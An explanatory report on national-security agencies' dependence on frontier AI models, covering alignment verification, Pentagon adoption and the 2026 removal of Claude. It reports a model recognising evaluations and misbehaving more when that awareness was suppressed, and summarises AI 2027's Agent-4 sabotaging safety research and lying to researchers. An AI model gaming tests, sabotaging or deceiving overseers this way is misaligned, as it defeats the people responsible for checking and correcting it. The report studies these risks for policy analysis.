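# National-security agencies that depend on frontier AI models

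## What do agencies buy from AI companies, and why might dependence matter?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of private companies build them and sell them to customers that include national-security agencies. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic's main competitors also supply the federal government. Agencies use the models to analyze intelligence, plan operations and support work in cyberspace. Nobody can yet verify what such a model would do in every situation. Some writers on AI risk therefore worry that a government could come to rely on a model so heavily that it would keep using it despite serious doubts about its safety.

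### What an agency receives

A frontier model is a large neural network. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text and then reward it for completing tasks, rather than writing rules for its behavior. Training sets the values of up to trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In the simplest use, a person types a request and the model writes an answer. The model works as an agent when the customer connects it to tools such as email or a code repository and lets it carry out a long task without a person directing each step.

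Most commercial customers send requests to a model on the supplier's servers and never receive its weights, so the supplier can watch for misuse, block a request or cut the customer off. For classified work, the supplier hands over a copy of the model, which then runs on a network that the government or its contractor controls.

Anthropic's role in a Pentagon deployment ends when it provides the model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order came in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025). Anthropic cannot see what military users ask, and it cannot alter the installed copy or shut it down. The copy does not change on its own. Anthropic also cannot patch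 it the way a software company patches a program, because a correction means training a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it for operations.

A supplier that discovers a fault in its model can warn the agency, offer a replacement, or refuse to deliver the next version, but it cannot recall the copy already in use. The decision to stop using the model therefore falls to the agency that relies on it.

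The supplier's remaining means of control is its usage policy, a contractual list of what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. When Anthropic refused to drop these last two restrictions, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude.

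### Why nobody can verify alignment

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A misaligned model pursues something else, and may do so very competently. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and two co-authors for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, illustrates the problem with an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin on an obstacle course. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. Both goals had produced the same behavior throughout training, so the training record could not have revealed the mistake.

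Engineers can work out what conventional software will do by tracing the rules in its code, but nobody can do this with the trillions of learned numbers in a frontier model. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a company can write down how its model should behave and train the model on that document, but cannot check whether the training worked.

The remaining option is testing, in which testers give the model realistic prompts and compare its answers with a baseline. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such tests can detect particular faults and set bounds on behavior under the conditions tried, but not outside them. More tests cover more conditions but never all of them, and war is especially likely to produce situations that nobody tested. Models can also recognize tests. CNAS reports that on some of Anthropic's own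 misalignment tests in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for the previous version. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more.

A model's alignment is unverified when the model has passed its tests but nobody can guarantee how it will behave elsewhere. This is true of every current frontier model. In the Anthropic case, the government conceded that the company's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A model with unverified alignment may be sound, but an unsound one can produce the same test results, so the customer may be unable to tell them apart from those results.

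### The argument from dependence

The worry about dependence runs in steps:

1. Agencies gain capability. A model that sorts intelligence faster, or finds flaws in an enemy's software, gives them an edge that rival states also want.
2. They reorganize work around the model. Staff stop doing the task by hand, and contractors build the model into other products.
3. Withdrawal now costs security, because the old way of working is gone or much slower.
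4. Doubts about the model's alignment are uncertain, and qualified people dispute them. No test settles the matter.
5. The customer therefore keeps the model, perhaps with some extra monitoring.

Much of this would also be true of a bank that depends on an aging computer system, but a regulator can order the bank to fix it. A defense department that cannot do without an AI model is part of the same government that would have to restrain the model if it were dangerous.

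Let *p* be the probability that the model is misaligned in a way that will cause serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the security the agency loses by giving the model up. An official who weighs only these should stop using the model when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Dependence raises *C*, but it also raises *H*, because an agency that relies on a model tends to give it more data and authority, which lets a faulty model do more damage. Dependence alone therefore does not make keeping the model the better choice, or even the more likely one.

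The argument assumes that officials give more weight to *C*, the loss from withdrawal, than to *p* × *H*, the expected harm, which is a reasonable expectation. The loss is immediate and affects the agency's own work, while the probability is a guess. If one adviser puts it at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 1,000, their estimates of the expected harm differ fiftyfold, and an official under pressure can choose the adviser who causes less trouble.

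Stated policy leans toward adopting AI quickly. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by CNAS, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of replacing established safety methods with ill-defined substitutes to speed up military adoption. These sources concern the adoption of models, not how officials would respond to a warning about a model already in use.

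### Two published versions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith asked why anyone would use a misaligned system, meaning a future AI that plans, understands its own situation, outperforms people at tasks that confer power, and would under some conditions seek power its users never meant it to have. He starts with the objection that people would avoid such a system, just as we would expect them not to fly if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air. Releasing unsafe products also hurts developers, so by this argument a system that visibly misbehaves will mostly stay in the laboratory.

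Carlsmith worries about AI systems that behave well in tests and are very useful. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans, who will design vaccines and military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment, and who would seize power if that got them more of either. The scientists may know this, but with a pandemic raging or a rival nation gaining strength, somebody will use the chimpanzees anyway, and those who abstain will fall behind. Carlsmith argues that a decision to deploy a system depends on what the decision-makers believe about its alignment and on what they stand to gain or lose if it is aligned or misaligned. Competition gives them more to lose by holding back. A misaligned system may also serve its users well for a long time before it does anything harmful.

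Carlsmith expects some early incidents, which he calls warning shots, but doubts they would be enough to solve the problem. Developers may correct the behavior they saw without fixing its cause, and more capable systems will better predict which misconduct people would catch, so warnings may become rarer while the problem remains. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He acknowledges weaknesses in his argument, noting that drug companies compete fiercely without an evident race to the bottom on safety and that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can come quickly. His account concerns the decision to deploy a system, before anyone depends on it. The argument from dependence applies the same weighing of risks and benefits to a later time, when the benefits are already part of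 daily work. The incentive to use the system should be stronger by then, though users will also have a longer record of the model's conduct to judge by.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain has built Agent-4, an AI researcher better than any human. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some safety research when they add noise to its workings, as though it had been spending effort on sabotage, and probes of its internals keep flagging thoughts of deception. Each sign has an innocent explanation. After a leak, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company while a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

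In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memory, and researchers then question the isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to an older model only after it has that proof.

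AI 2027 branches into two endings from the same starting point, so its committee votes are not evidence about which outcome is likelier. The reasons behind the votes are more useful. By the time of the vote, the company already depends on Agent-4 for much of its daily work and its cybersecurity, and the worried researchers cite that dependence as a reason to stop. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese competitor is close behind. The officials themselves become dependent after the vote, in the ending where the company races on. They talk to Agent-4's successor for hours a day, and the thought of losing it feels as disabling as losing a laptop and a best friend together. A government could therefore feel pressure from rivalry long before it feels pressure from dependence. The case also differs from ordinary procurement, because the committee is deciding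 about a company's internal research, not a tool that an agency has bought.

### The case that agencies are demanding customers

A security agency would arguably give up a model it doubted sooner than a private firm would, because suspicion is part of its work. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Federal law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems (the government's information systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work) by formally designating it a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government's wider measures but treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its own AI vendor as beyond dispute.

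The government also has powers that no private buyer has. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, notes that it is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. Tillipman argues that agencies can make participation a condition of their contracts without a new statute. The government has also restricted models already on the market. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes the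 episode as the government pulling a frontier model offline and then negotiating its return.

Agencies also have a self-interested reason to want models they can trust. A commander gains nothing from a planning tool that pursues the wrong objective, and CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on what agencies let models do.

This is strong evidence that the US government can act quickly against an AI company, but weaker evidence about alignment. The order to drop Claude came from a dispute over contract terms, and the Commerce order governed who could use two models. Neither was based on a finding that a model pursued the wrong goals. Tillipman adds that agency buyers generally lack the expertise and test facilities to assess a frontier model themselves, and that procurement does little to constrain how the government uses the tools, even if it disciplines the companies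 that sell them. Her earlier article, *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), calls regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate."

### Three decisions that share a name

People use "withdrawal" for decisions that differ a great deal in cost.

An agency can drop one supplier and move its work to a competitor's model. The main cost is that of switching, which falls as competitors catch up. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, depicts two companies only a month behind the leader, whereas in the original one company dominated the American field. Switching makes sense if the agency doubts a particular company or model, but it doesn't help if the same doubt applies equally to the replacement.

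An agency can keep a model but limit its use by restricting the data it can access, the tools it controls or the actions it may take without a person's approval. Agencies already do this. CNAS describes analysis systems with restricted data, planning systems without authority to carry out their plans, and cyber systems that run in closed environments under human oversight. Limiting a model costs less than removing it, and officials can tighten or loosen the limits quickly. CNAS reports growing pressure to loosen them as models improve.

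A government can also stop using a whole class of models, whoever makes them. For example, it could stop using all frontier models to choose military targets, or all agents above some skill level until someone finds a way to verify them. This is the only one of these decisions that fully addresses the general doubt, since no supplier can verify its model's alignment. *C* is also largest here, because the agency can't switch to a competitor's product. It has only older models, conventional software and its own staff, while rival states may keep using the models it gave up. A president can quickly order agencies to drop one company without leaving them in that position.

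## How much defense and intelligence work now runs on frontier models?

What an agency would lose by giving up a model depends on what it uses the model for. The Pentagon announces how many of its staff have tried an AI tool and how much it may pay a supplier, but it publishes much less about which operations would slow down or stop without AI tools.

### From a study group to a portal for three million people

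After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a Pentagon group called Task Force Lima spent almost 18 months studying generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) before the department decided it was worth investing in, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. Some agencies moved sooner, and defense and intelligence users had Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national-security customers.

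Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through Anthropic's partners. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System is the U.S. military's main data and targeting platform, took it into classified work. None of the Pentagon's other early frontier suppliers had models in classified work at that stage, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Other contractors built Claude into their products or used it to make them, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. An agency could therefore come to rely on Claude without buying it.

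In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which ran the department's central AI programs, awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. On July 14 it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. The office wanted the companies to develop agents but did not name the missions the agents would serve. Headquarters staff could already use commercial models through an Army workspace run by Ask Sage, and the office had models in Maven and other data platforms, according to the announcement reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*.

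GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial models, opened on December 9, 2025, with one product, a government edition of Google's Gemini. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed the whole workforce to introduce the portal, and a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on office computers. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some staff had not known the portal was coming.

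Officials said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI in December and announced the ChatGPT deal in February, but staff could not use Grok or ChatGPT until August 31, 2026. Even with willing suppliers and finished commercial products, reaching an unclassified network took more than six months. An agency that wanted to replace a model quickly would need to have approved the replacement beforehand.

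On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced separate agreements with frontier AI companies to put their technology on networks that carry secret and top-secret data. The first press release that morning listed seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and a startup called Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains, and the official release, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now lists eight. Accounts therefore differ on the number of companies.

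The eight companies do not represent eight rival models, since Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Some companies were still finalizing their contracts and the Pentagon gave no dates, so the announcement did not mean that the models were running. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in late September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still described extending frontier models to secret and top-secret networks as something the department was going to do.

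### How a government version differs from the public one

The public version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate safeguards watch for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Users also agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the safeguards are much weaker. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change what the model does. The usage policy is also looser and permits some intelligence collection that the public policy prohibits.

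In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to get the agency a model suited to its mission. Agencies want such models because people who study dangerous diseases, like intelligence analysts, have good reasons to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse. But once real-time safeguards can no longer intervene, the supplier's main protection against a model behaving badly is the model's training.

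The Pentagon's ChatGPT also runs separately from the public service, in government cloud infrastructure, and OpenAI does not use the data to train its public or commercial models, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. A former defense official who had helped with such preparations called them "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

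The Pentagon grades these environments by Impact Level, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers the most sensitive unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Claude was approved for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, and the GenAI.mil versions of ChatGPT and Grok have Level 5 approval. Impact Levels concern where data is kept and who can reach it, so a model could run at Level 7 without anyone having verified its alignment.

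The terms of use have changed the most. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. A month later, OpenAI described the safeguards on its GenAI.mil models as supporting "all lawful uses," and the May agreements cover "lawful operational use." Under such terms, the government rather than the supplier decides which legal uses are acceptable.

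### Paperwork, intelligence and targeting

Military staff use GenAI.mil mostly for office work. OpenAI listed summarizing policy documents, drafting contracting material and producing compliance checklists as typical tasks. A person familiar with OpenAI's military customers told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and routine, and that much of it involves personnel, logistics and contracts. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center, called the Pentagon "a world of paper." The department says AI has cut many tasks from months to days, but it has not published the measurements behind this claim.

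Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for that. Staff did this office work without the portal until December 2025, and they could presumably do it again, more slowly. Losing the portal would be a great inconvenience, but it would do much less harm than losing a tool in the middle of an operation.

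Less is publicly known about intelligence and cyber work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted both, but that doesn't show how often agencies used its models for either. Breaking Defense also noted reports that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at hacking, despite the administration's attempted ban. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities," so he at least thought it was doing something valuable.

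Maven is the best-documented case of AI in combat. It combines data and intelligence from separate systems and speeds up target selection. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Mazol's statement that the number passed 100,000 after the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped U.S. forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

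Commanders would struggle to keep that pace by hand, so this looks like use that a mission depends on. But the figure covers all of Maven, which fuses data and runs specialized algorithms that the Pentagon develops itself. In Harper's account, neither official said which frontier models were inside Maven or how many of the 13,000 strikes had involved one. Claude had been part of Maven before the dispute, so it is reasonable to suspect that a frontier model did some of the work. But the officials' remarks do not distinguish between summarizing reports for a targeting officer and recommending the target, which would be very different contributions.

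The evidence that the military depends on Maven is stronger than the evidence that it depends on any one model in the platform. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed military leaders to make Maven a program of record (a formally established program with its own place in the budget) by the end of the fiscal year in September. The Marine Corps widened its staff's access from October 1 (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data, the Pentagon's AI chief said (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Once people stop maintaining those systems, going back to them becomes harder every month, which is the second step of the argument from dependence. Palantir could in principle replace one model in Maven with another without moving its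 users. Dropping every frontier model at once would leave Maven with fewer abilities, and the military might have no older system to go back to.

### What the published figures count

The best-known dollar figures are ceilings, the most the government may order under an agreement. The four 2025 agreements total $800 million only if the Pentagon exercises every option, and Breaking Defense pointed out that it need not. Even the full amount would be less than 0.1 percent of an annual defense budget of roughly $1 trillion. The Pentagon did not disclose what, if anything, it would pay under the May 2026 agreements. Maven's ceiling has been above $1 billion since 2025, but that covers Palantir's platform, and the share that goes to frontier models is unknown.

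Spending on frontier models would be a poor guide to dependence on them even if the Pentagon published it. Cheap software can be very hard to remove once thousands of people have built their routines around it, while an expensive pilot project may have no lasting effect.

The number of users has grown quickly. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began, mostly through models the military had developed itself, according to Mazol. By the end of August 2026, 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War. That total includes people who had tried the portal only once.

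Average use of the portal is light. By May 2026, 1.3 million users had sent 57 million prompts, according to figures that CDO Magazine (2026) took from a Pentagon post. That is 44 prompts each in about five months, or two a week. Many users had joined late, so the average understates how often established users turned to the portal, but it does not suggest that the workforce would be unable to work without it. A minority use generative AI much more often. Mazol estimated that half a million people, about one in six of the department's personnel, use it "pretty much every day to do their jobs."

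A senior official said in April that staff had built 100,000 agents on the portal, and a week later the Pentagon spoke of "hundreds of thousands." By late May the portal had recorded about 870,000 agent sessions. Even on the lower count, that is an average of fewer than nine sessions per agent, so staff probably tried many of them a few times and then stopped using them.

In late September an official said that GenAI.mil had seen more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Two days earlier Mazol had said that 1.7 million people had ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating the August total, which dated from before most people could try ChatGPT and Grok on the portal. The two officials may also have been counting different things, such as people and accounts.

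All of these figures come from officials whose job is to promote adoption, and outsiders may soon have fewer figures to check. In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the new office to give the public the kind of information the CDAO had supplied. No comparable count of users has appeared for the intelligence agencies, which have probably built the models into their most sensitive work.

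### Where officials find the tools wanting

The officials who praise these tools also complain about them, mostly about computing power. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," Stanley said in September 2026, because neither the Pentagon nor industry has the capacity to run it all. Stanley wants the department to match the size of each model to its task to reduce the cost of each answer. Mazol said the problem is harder for classified work because the Pentagon cannot train a model on secret data in a commercial data center. It has therefore asked Congress to fund a program called AI Arsenal, which would include government-owned data centers run by contractors.

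Stanley also said the department is "really good at" choosing targets but not at keeping a long war supplied. The 13,000 strikes took 38 days, and the department has not yet connected its data on suppliers, purchasing and logistics well enough to plan for a fight of 90 or 180 days. AI has so far helped more with targeting than with supply, which limits how much of the war effort would suffer if the department lost access to the models.

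Kahn welcomed the May agreements as "long overdue" but said they would have no real effect at scale until the Pentagon trained staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to a machine. She thinks giving people several models helps, because they can compare the answers and see that the systems differ. Automation bias also matters for withdrawal, because staff who have stopped checking a model's work are less likely to notice that it has gone wrong.

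### Britain, France and Israel

Like the United States, France buys commercial models for its armed forces. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry awarded a framework agreement to Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops its own models, and announced it the following month. The agreement gives the French forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Britain's Ministry of Defence instead chose an American contractor, announcing a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI tools for military planning and targeting. The ministry therefore gets whatever models those tools contain through an American company.

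Israel's wartime use is the most closely documented. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Intelligence staff used the tools to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, then checked the results against Israel's own targeting systems. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft could do this because the unit was working in Microsoft's cloud.

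## How hard was it for the Pentagon to remove Claude?

When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026, the Pentagon had to remove Claude itself, because Anthropic could not cut off its access as Microsoft had cut off the Israeli unit's. The removal took a little over seven months, more than a month longer than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had allowed. He gave the order on the eve of the war with Iran, when the military had no other frontier model on its classified systems. The episode is the best evidence so far of how hard it is for a defense department to give up a model it relies on.

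### The quarrel over two limits

The dispute began over the GenAI.mil portal. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join the portal only if Anthropic dropped every restriction on the model and accepted "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language for three months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later read their emails and described the private talks as respectful throughout.

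Some of Amodei's reasons were technical. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake would be, and that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address.

The Pentagon replied that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and that its own policies restrict fully autonomous weapons, so the contract did not need to mention either. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael said in an interview for CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic declined, saying the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard the limits. According to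 Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), officials also thought the boundaries of the two categories were unclear, and a senior official said negotiating individual cases with a supplier was unworkable. Relations worsened after the military used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that the Pentagon claimed an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the raid afterwards, which Anthropic denied.

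On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, Pentagon contractors and every other agency. He also raised the opposite possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

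Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards and wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the department for no more than six months. Within hours, OpenAI had a deal to put its own models on classified networks. The strikes on Iran began that weekend, and two sources told CBS News that the military was using Claude in them.

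### A deadline that kept moving

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the whole department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, though the copy of the memo that reporters obtained is dated March 6. Commanders had to remove them from the systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and contractors had to remove them from all defense work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for work whose loss would stop or seriously harm an operation and where no viable alternative existed.

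Davies reissued the order on April 2, which restarted the 180 days. The two memos were almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The wording probably changed because a federal judge in California had blocked the designation a week earlier but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

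| Order | Who had to comply | Removal due |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | The Pentagon | August 27 |
| Davies's first memo, March 5 or 6 | The Pentagon and its contractors | September 2 |
| Davies's second memo, April 2 | The Pentagon and its contractors | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory notice, July 9 | The laboratory's contractors | September 1 |

Passing the order down took much of the 180 days. The Air Force did not issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until May 21. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on July 9, 98 days in, though some had heard earlier. Those contractors then had to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems. Software companies build on one another's services, so a firm may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude.

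Some people also stalled. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times (2026) that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to set up automated tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that a settlement would come before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to switch quickly to a competitor or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. The courts gave them some reason to wait. The California judge ruled for Anthropic on August 27, the day Hegseth's original six months ran out, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different law on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

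### What had to be replaced, and how long it took

The Pentagon had to replace Claude, get security approval for the new model, rebuild software that depended on Claude and retrain people who were used to it. By contrast, several civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and Treasury staff had lost it by the end of the following week. For agencies like these, removal could mean disabling an account or blocking a website.

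Changing the model is the quick part, taking minutes on a classified network, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A source close to Palantir called the swap simple. The way the military used Claude made it easier to remove. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, described it as more like a chatbot than an agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and had no connection to weapons. An agent with authority to act across many systems would presumably be harder to remove, because other systems would depend on its actions as well as its answers.

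Security approval takes much longer. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the classified-network agreements that left Anthropic out came on May 1, nine weeks after the order.

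Maven still relied heavily on Claude in late May, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). By September 10, Michael was saying that Maven had moved "months ago." If both accounts are right, the platform changed models in June or July, three to five months after the order and far faster than Saunders estimated. Replacing one chatbot with another may need less scrutiny than installing a new system, or reviewers may have hurried. A hurried review would be more likely to miss faults in the replacement, and there are few other chances to find them.

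Replacing the software built around Claude was more work than replacing the model itself. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). It therefore had to rebuild parts of Maven, and Reuters could not establish how long that would take. Prompts written for one model do not carry over cleanly to another. In March the Pentagon began having 25 heavy AI users across five theater commands compare models from OpenAI, Google and others. The models responded differently to the same prompts, and the testers got better results when they varied the wording for each model. Developers who had built agents on Claude to search large datasets expected to lose those agents.

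Removing Claude is also difficult because the code it wrote keeps running after the model is gone. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work Claude had helped produce. A customer who dropped a model over a contract would mainly face paperwork, but one who suspected the model of sabotage would have to inspect everything it had written.

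The time staff need to change their habits is the hardest part of the switch to estimate. People who have used a model for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, and she worried that automation bias would be somewhat worse early in a switch. Power users were the most exposed because they had built the most elaborate routines around Claude. One contractor said that the department's career IT staff hated the order because they had only just made operators comfortable with AI. Still, a senior official said in May that the power users in the comparison had resisted other models less than the Pentagon expected, although some had assumed they would prefer Anthropic's.

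### When Claude actually left

Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including everything in Maven and Palantir's other systems, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had been in active use for data analysis as late as the previous week. That detail comes secondhand from a Russian-language news report, hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026).

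The two accounts are consistent if the sources meant the last tenth of the work, which Michael had said would move at the end of September. If they meant Maven, Michael was either wrong about the most important system on the list or counting only part of it as moved. Michael had promised a quick exit, so he had reason to describe it favorably, and contractors who disliked the order had reason to stress how long Claude stayed in use.

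The size of the delay depends on the deadline used. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) counts more than a month beyond Hegseth's date and notes that nobody has explained the delay. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, gives about two months and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Two months is too long, because the announcement came 39 days after Hegseth's August 27 deadline. It also came less than a week after the date in Davies's second memo, so the Pentagon was roughly on time by its own revised schedule.

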